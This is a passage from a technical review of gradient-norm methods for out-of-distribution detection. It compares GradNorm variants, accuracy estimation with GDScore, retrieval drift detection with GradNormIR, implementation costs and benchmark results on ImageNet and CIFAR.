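*Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models* measured such differences in generative models, which learn the distribution of images rather than their classes. Gradient norms within a layer were of similar size across batches, but they differed by orders of magnitude between layers. The norms of randomly chosen layers weren't strongly correlated. In a model trained on photographs of faces, batches with the same gradient norm in one layer could still be separated into faces and OOD images by the norm in another. Adding the two norms would discard much of that information.

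The weak all-parameter result on ImageNet therefore doesn't show that the lower layers are uninformative. With the all-ones loss, Lee, Lehman and colleagues plotted the gradient norm of one convolutional layer in each residual block of a ResNet-18. OOD images had larger gradients throughout the network, though the difference was clearer in some layers than in others. Their trained detector receives each layer's norm separately and can learn how much weight to give it, but training requires both in-distribution and OOD examples.

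### Shallow and deep gradients on small networks

Igoe and colleagues call a gradient "shallow" if it covers only the last layer's weights and "deep" if it covers every layer. On their six pairs of MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10, GradNorm had a mean AUROC of 90.6% with shallow gradients and 89.2% with deep ones. For ExGrad, the means were 92.5% and 92.6%. These differences are small compared with the standard deviations across the pairs, which range from about 5 to 9 points.

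Deep GradNorm was better on three of the six pairs, by 1.1 to 3.0 points. Its lower mean comes mainly from the MNIST classifier, where it dropped 8.2 points with CIFAR-10 as the out-of-distribution data and 6.0 with SVHN. ExGrad changed by at most 1.6 points on any pair.

For that MNIST classifier, whether the lower layers help depends on the norm. The next table shows the score that averages the per-label gradient norms with equal weights.

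| Norm | OOD set | Shallow AUROC | Deep AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | CIFAR-10 | 85.7 | 71.7 |
| L1 | SVHN | 93.9 | 79.0 |
| Squared L2 | CIFAR-10 | 90.3 | 95.7 |
| Squared L2 | SVHN | 97.6 | 98.6 |

Including all layers lowers detection performance by about 14 to 15 points with the L1 norm, but raises it by 5.4 and 1.0 points with the squared L2 norm on the same network and images. The L1 results are consistent with large, uninformative layers dominating the sum, although nobody has published the separate layer norms that would confirm this. Huang and colleagues varied the depth and the order of the norm in separate experiments, so their comparison can't rule out a similar interaction between the two on ImageNet.

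### BatchGrad and the feature-extraction hypothesis

Igoe and colleagues also designed a score specifically to test the feature-extraction hypothesis. Because a network can fit a single image without learning new features, their BatchGrad score adds one training image $x_c$ from each class $c$ to the loss:

$$S_{\mathrm{BG}}(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{C} p_k(x)\left\|\nabla_\theta\Big(\log p_k(x) + \sum_{c=1}^{C}\log p_c(x_c)\Big)\right\|_1$$

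To do well on this loss, a network must label the new image while still labelling the training images correctly, which requires a real mapping from images to classes. Igoe and colleagues argue that if the hypothesis were right, the deep version should beat the shallow one. The deep version had a mean AUROC of 78.7%, against 92.5% for the shallow one, so they conclude that the hypothesis doesn't explain why gradient scores work.

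The results for each pair look different from the averages:

| ID set | OOD set | BatchGrad, shallow | BatchGrad, deep | ExGrad, shallow | ExGrad, deep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | CIFAR-10 | 96.3 | 95.0 | 96.3 | 96.5 |
| MNIST | SVHN | 97.5 | 97.4 | 97.5 | 97.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | MNIST | 92.1 | 50.2 | 92.1 | 91.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 92.0 | 50.5 | 91.9 | 92.1 |
| SVHN | MNIST | 85.1 | 84.3 | 84.0 | 83.0 |
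| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 92.2 | 94.7 | 93.1 | 94.7 |

Deep BatchGrad fails only on the two pairs that use the CIFAR-10 classifier. On the other four, the deep and shallow versions average 92.9% and 92.8%. Deep ExGrad, the same score without the added training images, works normally on the CIFAR-10 classifier. That network's lower-layer gradients are evidently good enough for a detector, so the failure must come from adding the training images.

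The formula shows one way this could happen. Let $G$ be the gradient contributed by the training images, which is the same for every test image, and let $g_k = \nabla_\theta \log p_k(x)$. If every entry of $G$ is larger in absolute value than the matching entry of each $g_k$, the signs of $G$ decide all the absolute values, and

$$\sum_{k=1}^{C} p_k\,\|G + g_k\|_1 = \|G\|_1 + \operatorname{sign}(G)\cdot\sum_{k=1}^{C} p_k\, g_k = \|G\|_1.$$

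The last sum vanishes because the average of the $g_k$ under $p$ is always zero. Every image then gets the same score, and the AUROC is 50%, almost exactly the published value. It isn't certain that this is what happened, because Shallow BatchGrad works on the same classifier. For this explanation to hold, either $G$ would have to be large in the lower layers but not in the last one, or the two runs would have to have used different training images.

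When $G$ is small, the test has the opposite problem, because the training images add almost nothing to the gradient. A well-trained classifier already gives their correct labels a probability close to 1, so their loss is almost flat at the current weights. BatchGrad then reduces to ExGrad. The shallow columns in the table agree to within 1.1 points on every pair, which suggests that the added images had hardly any effect there.

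BatchGrad is therefore weak evidence against the hypothesis. Changing the weights would eventually raise the loss on the training images, but a gradient at the current weights barely reflects this because it measures slope, not curvature. A more direct test would fit each new image together with training images and measure how far the weights in each layer moved. The four valid pairs do support the more modest claim that, on these small networks, ExGrad-type scores gain almost nothing from the lower layers.

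### One gradient per image

Classifiers usually process images in batches because a graphics processor (GPU) is much faster when it works on many at once. Scores such as MSP are easy to compute in batches, since each image has its own output. Weight gradients are harder because all the images share the same weights, and an ordinary backward pass adds up the gradients of the whole batch. Training uses this sum, but a detector needs the gradient of each image. If one image has a gradient of 0.6 for some weight and another has −0.4, the pass returns 0.2, and the detector can't recover the two values.

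Input gradients don't have this problem. Each image's pixels affect only its own loss, so ODIN can get a separate pixel gradient for every image from one backward pass over the batch.

The simplest way to compute a separate gradient for each image is to loop over the images and run one backward pass for each, but this leaves most of the GPU idle. Vectorising the computation avoids the loop. The programmer writes a function that returns the gradient for one image, and a transformation such as PyTorch's `vmap` applies it to the whole batch with batched operations. This takes essentially the same multiplications as an ordinary backward pass, but the program doesn't sum the results over the images, so it has to store a separate gradient for each one.

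For a classifier with 2,048 features and 1,000 classes, the storage at four bytes per number would be:

| Quantity | Numbers per image | Memory for 64 images |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient for all weights of a 101-layer ResNet | 44.5 million | 11.4 GB |
| Gradient for the last layer's weights | 2.05 million | 0.52 GB |
| $h$ and $p$ | 3,048 | 0.8 MB |

A program can lower peak memory by computing the norm of each layer's gradient as soon as the gradient is available, then discarding the gradient. For fully connected layers, it can avoid forming per-image gradients by using Goodfellow's method, which multiplies the norm of the layer's input by the norm of the gradient with respect to the layer's output. GradNorm's closed form does this for the last layer, using two sums after the forward pass.

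### Arithmetic and measured times

At each layer, a full backward pass computes a gradient for the weights and an error for the layer below. Each takes about as much arithmetic as the layer's forward computation, so a forward and backward pass together take about three times the arithmetic of a forward pass alone. A score for block 4 needs the errors only down to block 4, whereas a score for block 1 needs them nearly all the way to the image. This is why Huang and colleagues say that gradients near the output take less computation.

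They call the last-layer computation negligible but report no timings, though operation counts support the claim. *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization* (2025) gives about 5.4 billion operations for a forward and backward pass through a ResNet-18. That network has 512 features, so its last-layer gradient for 1,000 classes takes about half a million multiplications, or roughly 0.01% of that total. Running a separate backward pass for every image can still take much longer than the operation counts suggest.

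Huang and colleagues also warn that the all-layer gradients in Lee and AlRegib's method can become intractable for larger models. The warning seems exaggerated for computation, since training a network runs the same backward pass many times. The memory needed for separate gradients is the more serious limit.

*Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) timed several detectors on 10,000 images with an ImageNet ResNet-18. The energy score took 18.39 milliseconds per batch, and ODIN took 89.33, or 4.86 times as long. ODIN runs a forward pass, a backward pass to the pixels and a second forward pass. If each forward pass takes as long as the energy score, the backward pass takes about 52.5 milliseconds. A score based on gradients for all layers would then take roughly 71 milliseconds, nearly four times as long as the energy score, plus any extra time needed to keep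 each image's gradients separate.

In the same test, five methods whose extra work is proportional to the number of features took only 1% to 5% longer than the energy score. Computing the two sums in GradNorm's closed form should add an amount of time in that range.

Stopping the backward pass early also saves time. *Gradient Short-Circuit* (2025) describes a detector that modifies a network's features. One version runs a second forward pass, while the other uses an approximation that needs only one forward pass and a partial backward pass. On a CIFAR-100 DenseNet processing one image at a time, the approximation cut computing time by nearly half, which suggests that the partial backward pass takes little time compared with a forward pass.

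Seleznova and colleagues compute gradients for a subset of the parameters and process images in batches. Their detector handled more than 100 images per second on ImageNet. On CIFAR it was about as fast as MSP and ODIN, so a well-batched gradient method doesn't have to be slow on small networks.

In language models, too, the backward pass may only need to reach the last few layers. *Grad Detect* (Kamat, Blake and Werness, 2026) predicts whether a model's answer to a question will be wrong by comparing the directions of the model's gradients with those for labelled examples. It uses only one weight matrix in each layer. Across eleven models, the last five layers held over 97% of the useful signal, so leaving out the earlier layers reduced accuracy only slightly.

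### What public implementations compute

The `detectors` library computes last-layer gradients one image at a time, although the closed form would score a whole batch at once and give the same ranking.

pytorch-ood uses `vmap` in its GradNormKL class on PyTorch 2.0 or later, and a loop on older versions. The documentation recommends restricting the score to the last layer and switching off gradients for the rest of the network. In a usage example, pytorch-ood's *GradNormKL* does this for a CIFAR-10 classifier with batches of 64. On the batched path, however, the code passes every parameter to PyTorch's differentiation function, which computes gradients for all of them even when they are switched off elsewhere. The filter then discards the unwanted ones. The score covers the right layer, but the program still pays for a full backward pass and for storing the separate gradients.

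The binary cross-entropy in this class also doesn't have the gradient $p_j - 1/C$ that the documentation gives. Its logit gradient is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_j} = r_j - p_j\sum_{k=1}^{C} r_k, \qquad r_k = \frac{p_k - 1/C}{1 - p_k}.$$

The code's output factor is zero for a uniform output, like GradNorm's $V$, but gives more weight to a single dominant class. With 1,000 classes, $V$ is 1.98 for an output split evenly among ten dog breeds and 1.998 for a fully confident output, while the code's factor is 1.98 for the first and 3.996 for the second. The two losses therefore treat confusion among a few similar classes quite differently, and published GradNorm results may not carry over to the code.

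The documentation for the library's other class, GradNorm, describes Lee and AlRegib's all-ones loss on the logits, but the code applies the softmax first. The loss then becomes $-\sum_k \log p_k$, whose logit gradient is $C(p_j - 1/C)$. This is $C$ times the logit gradient in Huang and colleagues' GradNorm method.

For the last layer's weights, the class thus computes the squared L2 version of the score from Huang and colleagues, but treats high values as OOD instead of ID. On their ImageNet classifier, the L2 version had an average AUROC of 79.00%, so the reversed score would have 21.00%. According to pytorch-ood, the class tends to perform poorly because it adds up the norms of all layers, with AUROCs near 50% when the ID and OOD sets are of similar complexity. Another likely cause is the mismatch between the loss and the direction of the score.

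Users who want the published last-layer score can avoid both classes. Given a batch of feature vectors `h` and softmax outputs `p` for `C` classes, one line of PyTorch computes it without any gradients:

```python
scores = h.abs().sum(dim=1) * (p - 1 / C).abs().sum(dim=1)
```

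## Gradient norms with other losses and for other tasks

The one-line formula works only for a classifier with a fixed list of classes, and it tests only whether a single input is familiar. Gradient norms can also be used with other models and for other tasks. *Leveraging Gradients for Unsupervised Accuracy Estimation under Distribution Shift* (Xie, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) uses them to estimate a classifier's accuracy on a whole set of unlabelled images. *When Should Dense Retrievers Be Updated in Evolving Corpora?* (Ko, Kim and colleagues, 2025) uses them to look for documents that a search model, which has no classes, will fail to find. Both methods treat a large gradient as a bad sign, the reverse of GradNorm.

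### Estimating accuracy on a whole dataset

A classifier trained on catalogue photographs of office equipment will make more mistakes on webcam pictures of the same equipment. The classes haven't changed, so the new pictures aren't OOD in the sense used so far. The practical question is how far the accuracy has dropped, but measuring that directly would mean labelling the pictures by hand.

The score that Xie and colleagues propose, GDScore, avoids the labelling:

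1. Run every image in the test set through the classifier.
2. If an image's top softmax probability is above 0.5, use the predicted class as its label. Otherwise pick a label at random from all the classes.
3. Average the cross-entropy over the whole set and compute its gradient for the last layer's weights.
4. Take the norm of that single gradient, with order 0.3. A high value means low accuracy.

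For $m$ images, with each label written as a vector $y_i$ that has a one for its class and zeros elsewhere, the score is

$$S(\mathcal{D}) = \left\| \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} h_i\,(p_i - y_i)^\top \right\|_{0.3}.$$

GradNorm takes the norm of each image's gradient, whereas GDScore averages the gradients before taking the norm, so they can cancel. Suppose two images both have the features $(1,1)$ and the output $(0.5, 0.5)$, and the random labels are class 1 for one and class 2 for the other. Each gradient has an L1 norm of 2, but their average is zero. GDScore therefore doesn't factor into a feature norm and an output factor, and it can't be computed from the norms of the individual images' gradients.

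After training, the individual gradients on the training set are not zero, but they nearly cancel, so their average is close to zero. A large average gradient on new images therefore suggests that the last layer does not fit them, provided the substitute labels are good enough.

GDScore's random labels connect it to GradNorm, because a label drawn uniformly from $C$ classes gives an expected logit gradient of $p_j - 1/C$, the same as GradNorm's. Over a large test set, GDScore in effect uses GradNorm's loss for the doubtful images and the one-hot loss for the confident ones. The score would fail if every output were uniform, because it would be close to zero even though accuracy was no better than chance. The paper's theory doesn't rule this out, because it only gives an upper bound on the gradient norm.

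Xie and colleagues tested the score by computing it for many altered versions of a dataset, such as CIFAR-10 with 19 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity. They report $R^2$, the share of variation in true accuracy explained by a linear fit to the scores. The table gives their figures for a ResNet-18. Average confidence is the mean of the top softmax probabilities.

| Trained on | Average confidence | GradNorm | GDScore |
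|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.869 | 0.951 | 0.972 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.916 | 0.978 | 0.983 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.670 | 0.894 | 0.971 |
| Office-31 | 0.470 | 0.596 | 0.675 |
| Office-Home | 0.795 | 0.848 | 0.876 |
| Entity-30 | 0.570 | 0.964 | 0.970 |
| Living-17 | 0.913 | 0.942 | 0.949 |

Xie and colleagues' results give little support to their conclusion that OOD detection and accuracy estimation can't be tackled with the same tools. GradNorm is within 0.03 of GDScore on five of the seven datasets and achieves most of GDScore's improvement over average confidence. The two scores' opposite directions don't affect this measure, since a falling line can fit as well as a rising one. On ImageNet, average confidence reached 0.981 over three architectures, against 0.986 for GDScore.

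The confidence threshold matters mainly for natural changes in the images. On corrupted CIFAR-10, $R^2$ stayed between 0.959 and 0.972 for every threshold from 0 to 0.9. On Office-31, which has photographs of the same kinds of objects from different sources, $R^2$ was 0.495 when every prediction counted as a label, 0.667 at the default threshold of 0.5, and 0.114 at 0.8.

A score can track the accuracy of a dataset quite well even if it is almost useless for single inputs, so an $R^2$ of 0.97 doesn't mean that the gradient can be used to pick out the images the classifier got wrong. For example, a per-image score might average 1.0 for correct predictions and 1.1 for wrong ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. It would rank a wrong prediction above a correct one only 53% of the time. But its average over 10,000 images would have a random error of about 0.01, and a drop in accuracy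 from 90% to 40% would raise that average by 0.05.

The dataset-level score rises and falls with the error rate but isn't a percentage, so converting it to an accuracy requires fitting a line on test sets with known labels.

### GradNormIR: scoring documents for a search model

A dense retriever is a neural network that converts a text into a vector, called an embedding. A search system uses it to embed a query, then returns the documents whose embeddings are most similar to the query's. The retriever may become less accurate as the document collection changes. Ko and colleagues give the example of a retriever trained on texts about Taylor Swift's song "Willow", which may return those texts for a question about Google's quantum chip of the same name.

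Their method, GradNormIR, is meant to find such problems before the new documents go into the search index, when there are no user queries to test with. It defines a document as OOD if the retriever leaves it out of the top results for a query that the document answers. Even a document about a well-covered topic is OOD if too many similar documents rank above it.

Retrievers usually learn with the InfoNCE loss, a cross-entropy that asks for one relevant document to be more similar to the query than several irrelevant ones. GradNormIR builds this loss from the documents alone. For each document $d$:

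1. Encode $d$ and set a random 2% of the last hidden layer's output to zero, a form of dropout. The remaining steps use this altered document as the query.
2. Find the most similar documents in the collection and take the top eight as "positives", on the assumption that they are relevant to $d$.
3. For each positive $d_i^+$, take the four documents most similar to it from outside the pool of likely positives. These are the "hard negatives", $d_{ij}^-$.
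4. Compute the loss for each positive. Here $a_i$ is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of $d$ and the positive, $b_{ij}$ is the similarity between $d$ and the $j$-th hard negative, and $\tau$ is a temperature, 0.05 for most of the retrievers:

$$L_i = \log\Big(1 + \sum_{j=1}^{4} e^{(b_{ij} - a_i)/\tau}\Big)$$

5. Backpropagate each loss to all the retriever's parameters, take the L2 norm of the gradient, and average the eight norms.

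The dropout is meant to expose fragile embeddings. Ko and colleagues reason that if the retriever represents $d$ well, losing 2% of the values should hardly change which neighbours it finds, whereas with a poor representation the neighbours change and the loss produces larger gradients.

This loss equals the cross-entropy of a softmax over the five candidate documents with a one-hot target. The score has the opposite direction to GradNorm because the target comes from the retriever's own output. If $q$ is the probability of the positive, the gradient with respect to the five similarities has an L1 norm of $2(1-q)/\tau$. Apart from the temperature, this is the same expression as for a classifier's predicted class. With a similarity of 0.80 for the positive and 0.70 for each negative, $q$ is 0.65 and the norm is 14. If the negatives are at 0.78, $q$ falls to 0.27 and the norm rises to 29. Large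 gradients therefore come from documents with nearly equal similarities, whether the subject is new or the collection contains many near-duplicates.

GradNorm's feature factor has no counterpart when the loss uses cosine similarity. Cosine similarity does not depend on the length of an embedding, and its derivative with respect to the embedding is inversely proportional to that length. A longer embedding therefore makes the gradient smaller, at least before backpropagation continues into the rest of the network.

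### Which documents it flags

GradNormIR flags a document if its score is above the average for 3,000 documents from Natural Questions, a dataset used to train all the tested retrievers. Ko and colleagues then checked how often the retrievers found the flagged documents in ten datasets from BEIR, a public search benchmark with real query-document pairs. The figures are the percentages of pairs whose document appeared in the top 100 results, averaged over the datasets. A lower figure for flagged documents means better detection.

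| Retriever | All documents | Flagged by the best competing method | Flagged by GradNormIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| BGE | 73.48 | 70.31 | 65.03 |
| Contriever | 66.06 | 63.87 | 61.46 |
| E5 | 70.00 | 68.33 | 65.59 |
| GTE | 73.55 | 71.74 | 68.62 |

The three competing methods flagged the same number of documents as GradNormIR. One measures how far a document's hidden vectors lie from those of familiar documents, another uses distances to cluster centres, and the third has a language model write a question about the document and checks where the document ranks for that question. GradNormIR beat all three on average for every retriever, but the documents it flagged were only four to eight points harder to find than documents in general.

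Much of the difference comes from DBPedia, where BGE's retrieval rate drops from 59.67% for all documents to 31.49% for the flagged ones. On Quora the two rates are almost equal because the retriever finds nearly every document. They are also close on TREC-COVID, at 16.53% and 15.22%, because each query has hundreds of relevant documents, more than even a perfect retriever could fit into the top 100.

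Hard negatives and dropout each helped most of the retrievers. Adding dropout lowered the average rate for flagged documents by 0.8 points for BGE, 1.0 for Contriever and 2.1 for GTE, and made no difference for E5.

### When to update the retriever

A collection counts as OOD if GradNormIR flags more than half of its documents. Ko and colleagues used this rule to decide when to retrain Contriever as the ten BEIR collections arrived one after another. They measured recall, the share of relevant documents in the top 100, relative to a retriever fine-tuned for each collection alone. This relative recall fell to around 80% without updates but stayed around 90% with the six updates that GradNormIR triggered. From the sixth collection onwards, GradNormIR did better than retraining on every collection. The competing methods, also with six updates each, did worse than retraining on every collection.

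The published ratios don't match the 50% rule. For Contriever, GradNormIR flags more than half of the documents in only one collection, SciFact, at 50.2%, but an appendix lists seven collections as OOD, including Touché at 11.1%. The six highest ratios lie between 36% and 50% and the next is 23%, so a cut-off of about 30% would select exactly six. Retraining also changes the retriever and therefore the later ratios, which may explain part of the mismatch. The update experiment is reasonable evidence that six well-chosen updates can outperform ten, but weak evidence for the 50% rule.

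The document threshold is also uncertain, because the method section describes it as the median for familiar documents, while the experiments use the average. With the median, half of the familiar documents would be above the threshold, so an entirely familiar collection would be at the 50% cut-off. Ko and colleagues don't report what share of the Natural Questions documents exceeds the average, which makes a ratio of 10% or 40% hard to interpret.

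Ratios are easier to use for comparing retrievers. In another experiment, Ko and colleagues chose the retriever with the fewest flagged documents for each collection. The chosen retrievers had an average recall of 77.5%, compared with 78.1% for the best possible choices and 74.3% for the method based on hidden vectors. But the published ratios favour GTE on seven of the ten collections, and the comparison doesn't include always using GTE.

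This takes a lot of computation because each document needs gradients for eight losses over the whole network. For E5, which has 560 million parameters, scoring the 15,000 documents of TREC-COVID took almost four hours on four GPUs, including 25 minutes to find the neighbours. Scoring only a random 10% of the documents takes much less computation. In tests on four collections, doing so changed the retrieval rates of the flagged documents by at most 3.4 points.

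### Boxes and pixels

Using the model's own prediction as the target also works for object detectors, which draw boxes around objects in an image and label them. Their training loss compares the boxes with human annotations. *Gradient-Based Quantification of Epistemic Uncertainty for Deep Object Detectors* (2021) replaces the annotation with the detector's own prediction, formatted as an annotation, and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's weights. A large norm indicates an uncertain prediction. The method also summarizes the gradient with numbers other than the norm, since the norm doesn't capture everything useful in it.

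In semantic segmentation, the network assigns a class to every pixel, so an unfamiliar object appears as a patch of unfamiliar pixels. *Pixel-wise Gradient Uncertainty for Convolutional Neural Networks applied to Out-of-Distribution Segmentation* computes a loss gradient for each pixel and treats large values as a sign of a wrong class or an unknown object. If the last layer applies the same linear map at every position, each pixel has its own feature vector and softmax output, and the norm factorises at each pixel just as it does for a whole image. This avoids a separate backward pass for each of a million pixels, which would be far too slow. The paper reports negligible extra computation, no additional training, and better results than comparable methods on SegmentMeIfYouCan, a benchmark of road scenes with unexpected objects.

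### What a norm discards

A gradient's norm is its length. It discards the gradient's direction, which determines how much a training step would change each weight relative to the others. Suppose training images have gradients along $(1,0,0)$ or $(0,1,0)$, depending on their class. Test gradients of $(3,0,0)$ and $(0,0,3)$ have the same norm, but only the first points in the same direction as a training gradient. A detector needs some record of the training data to use this difference, whereas GradNorm needs only the trained network.

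GradPCA, the detector from Seleznova and colleagues, keeps an average gradient for each class. It relies on the observation that inputs of the same class have similar gradients in a well-trained network, so a few directions account for most ID gradients. If $P$ projects onto those directions and $g$ is the test input's gradient minus the overall average, the score is $\|Pg\|/\|g\|$. This is the cosine of the angle between $g$ and its projection, so it does not depend on the length of $g$. The method stores one vector per class, each as long as the gradient. For a last layer with 1,000 classes and 2.05 million weights, these vectors take up 8.2 GB, so it helps to use fewer parameters.

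GradOrth instead stores typical directions of the features, which takes far less space. Behpour and colleagues estimate these directions from ten random training images per class on ImageNet and five per class on CIFAR, and keep enough of them to cover 97% of the features' squared size. With 2,048 features, the stored directions take up at most 17 MB. Unlike GradPCA's score, GradOrth's depends on the gradient's size as well as its direction. GROOD also compares a test input's gradient with information from the training data.

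Other methods store average gradients for purposes besides OOD detection at test time. For language models, Kamat and colleagues average the gradients of correct answers, incorrect answers and refusals, which requires labelled examples of all three. *Medix* (Abbas, Falahati and colleagues, 2025) stores only the average gradient of the labelled ID images and uses it to sort a mixed, unlabelled collection. It repeatedly removes the images that pull the collection's median gradient furthest from that average, then uses them as OOD examples to train a separate detector.

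## Reported gains and what later benchmarks measured

Most of the evidence for GradNorm as an OOD detector comes from image classifiers, beginning with an ImageNet comparison in the original paper. Huang and colleagues compared five detectors on the same images, resized to 480 × 480 pixels, using a BiT-S classifier (a ResNetv2-101 that Google had already trained on ImageNet-1k). None of the detectors changed the network. Each cell gives FPR95 (with ID as the positive class), then AUROC.

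| OOD set | MSP | ODIN | Energy | Mahalanobis | GradNorm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 63.69 / 87.59 | 62.69 / 89.36 | 64.91 / 88.48 | 96.34 / 46.33 | 50.03 / 90.33 |
| SUN | 79.98 / 78.34 | 71.67 / 83.92 | 65.33 / 85.32 | 88.43 / 65.20 | 46.48 / 89.03 |
| Places | 81.44 / 76.76 | 76.27 / 80.67 | 73.02 / 81.37 | 89.75 / 64.46 | 60.86 / 84.82 |
| Textures | 82.73 / 74.45 | 81.31 / 76.30 | 80.87 / 75.79 | 52.23 / 72.10 | 61.42 / 81.07 |
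| Average | 76.96 / 79.29 | 72.99 / 82.56 | 71.03 / 82.74 | 81.69 / 62.02 | 54.70 / 86.31 |

GradNorm has the highest AUROC on every set and the lowest FPR95 on every set except Textures, where Mahalanobis does better. GradNorm's average FPR95 is 16.33 percentage points lower than that of the energy score, which the abstract reports as "16.33%". The relative reduction is 23%.

GradNorm's AUROC is only 3.57 points higher than energy's. AUROC in effect averages over all thresholds, and GradNorm's advantage is much larger at the threshold that accepts 95% of in-distribution images. There it detects about 45 of every 100 OOD images, compared with 29 for energy.

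The Mahalanobis baseline was unusually weak here, with an AUROC below chance on iNaturalist. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* notes that normalising the features later fixed much of this method's poor performance on ImageNet, so energy and ODIN are fairer comparisons. The exact margin is also uncertain. In a separate experiment on model size, Huang and colleagues report 55.84% and 84.63% for what appears to be the same network, which would roughly halve the AUROC gain over energy. They don't explain the difference.

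### The 2021 results on CIFAR

An appendix to the same paper repeats the comparison with a ResNet-20, a very small convolutional network, trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The cells have the same format.

| ID set | OOD set | MSP | Energy | GradNorm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 66.09 / 89.86 | 49.80 / 91.97 | 17.76 / 96.66 |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN (crop) | 37.73 / 94.87 | 3.86 / 99.03 | 0.23 / 99.87 |
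| CIFAR-10 | Places365 | 70.05 / 85.99 | 46.48 / 90.55 | 57.85 / 85.20 |
| CIFAR-10 | Textures | 68.23 / 87.62 | 58.67 / 88.79 | 37.71 / 90.76 |
| CIFAR-10 | Average | 60.53 / 89.59 | 39.70 / 92.59 | 28.39 / 93.12 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 86.33 / 72.56 | 89.03 / 76.42 | 76.77 / 79.35 |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN (crop) | 66.33 / 82.06 | 21.90 / 95.90 | 1.12 / 99.69 |
| CIFAR-100 | Places365 | 87.57 / 69.05 | 82.55 / 72.98 | 88.74 / 65.99 |
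| CIFAR-100 | Textures | 90.64 / 64.02 | 88.81 / 66.74 | 57.75 / 81.83 |
| CIFAR-100 | Average | 82.72 / 71.92 | 70.57 / 78.01 | 56.10 / 81.72 |

GradNorm's average AUROC is 3.71 points higher than energy's on CIFAR-100 but only 0.53 points higher on CIFAR-10. On Places365, its AUROC is lower than energy's in both cases, by 5.35 and 6.99 points, and also lower than MSP's. Its averages are still higher than energy's because it does very well on images of house numbers, textures and cropped scenes.

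### Results on OpenOOD v1.5

The OpenOOD v1.5 benchmark tests 20 post-hoc methods on shared networks and test sets. For the three smaller ID sets, Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 three times and averaged the results. For ImageNet-1k, they used a public ResNet-50. Yixuan Li, the last author of the GradNorm paper, also co-authored this benchmark. Each cell gives near-OOD AUROC, then far-OOD AUROC, and the last column ranks GradNorm by AUROC among the post-hoc methods with results.

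| ID set | MSP | Energy | GradNorm | Rank of GradNorm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.03 / 90.73 | 87.58 / 91.21 | 54.90 / 57.55 | 19th / 19th of 20 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.27 / 77.76 | 80.91 / 79.77 | 70.13 / 69.14 | 15th / 17th of 20 |
| ImageNet-200 | 83.34 / 90.13 | 82.50 / 90.86 | 72.75 / 84.26 | 15th / 15th of 20 |
| ImageNet-1k | 76.02 / 85.23 | 75.89 / 89.47 | 72.96 / 90.25 | 13th / 6th of 19 |

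GradNorm beats MSP in only one of the eight comparisons, far-OOD detection on ImageNet-1k. On CIFAR-10 it is barely better than guessing.

ImageNet-200 is a 200-class subset of ImageNet-1k, and both benchmarks use the same OOD sets. On far-OOD images, GradNorm is six points worse than MSP with the 200-class classifier and five points better with the 1,000-class one. This fits Igoe and colleagues' suggestion that the feature factor helps when the ID task is hard. But the classifiers also differ in architecture (ResNet-18 versus ResNet-50) and training recipe, so the number of classes may not be the cause.

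Zhang and colleagues also ran a "full-spectrum" test, in which the ID images include corrupted photographs, drawings and other unusual pictures of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. A good detector should accept all of these as ID.

| Detector | Standard near / far | Full-spectrum near / far |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 76.02 / 85.23 | 60.79 / 72.32 |
| GradNorm | 72.96 / 90.25 | 62.70 / 83.49 |

GradNorm's AUROC falls less than MSP's and overtakes it on near-OOD images, though at 62.70% it is still weak. The smaller drop is probably because a classifier becomes less confident on corrupted images, and MSP uses only that confidence, while GradNorm also uses the feature norm.

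### The smaller gain on ImageNet

GradNorm's far-OOD lead over energy on ImageNet-1k is 0.78 points in OpenOOD v1.5, down from 3.57 in 2021. Most of the drop seems to come from the choice of test sets. Hassan, Ngo and colleagues (2026), in *DAVIS*, re-ran nine established detectors on an ImageNet ResNet-50. Their test sets included all four OOD sets from 2021 and OpenImage-O, a varied collection of photographs in OpenOOD's far-OOD group.

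In their results on the four original sets, GradNorm averages 90.2% AUROC and 36.5% FPR95, compared with 87.0% and 57.7% for energy. So the 2021 gain also appears on a second network and in a different research group's tests. On OpenImage-O, however, GradNorm has an AUROC of 80.44%, the lowest of the nine detectors, while energy has 87.08%. OpenOOD v1.5 includes OpenImage-O and leaves out SUN and Places, two sets on which GradNorm does well.

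The near-OOD weakness also appears in both studies. Hassan and colleagues report that GradNorm is about level with MSP on SSB-hard, with an AUROC of 71.95% against 72.08%. It is clearly worse on NINCO, a small, hand-checked set, with 74.06% against 79.94%.

### The contradiction on CIFAR-10

On CIFAR-10, the AUROC for far-OOD images falls from 93.12% in the GradNorm paper to 57.55% in OpenOOD v1.5. The two experiments differ in several ways:

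| | Huang and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Network | ResNet-20 | ResNet-18 |
| Training length | 100 epochs | 100 epochs |
| Learning rate | 0.1, cut tenfold at epochs 50, 75 and 90 | 0.1, falling smoothly along a cosine curve |
| Far-OOD sets | SVHN, Textures, Places365, LSUN (crop) | SVHN, Textures, Places365, MNIST |
| Implementation | the paper's own code | the benchmark's code |

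The figure of 57.55% is an average over three runs with a standard deviation of 3.22 points, so an unlucky training run can't explain it. A wrong sign can't explain it either, because reversing the score would lower the figure to 42.45%.

The change of test sets is also too small to account for the gap. Three of the four OpenOOD sets were also used in 2021, when GradNorm averaged 90.9% AUROC on them. Even with an AUROC of zero on MNIST, the fourth set, it would have averaged 68.2% across all four. OpenOOD v1.5 removes some Places365 images that overlap with the CIFAR classes, but the energy method performs about the same in both studies, so the shared sets can't have become much harder in general.

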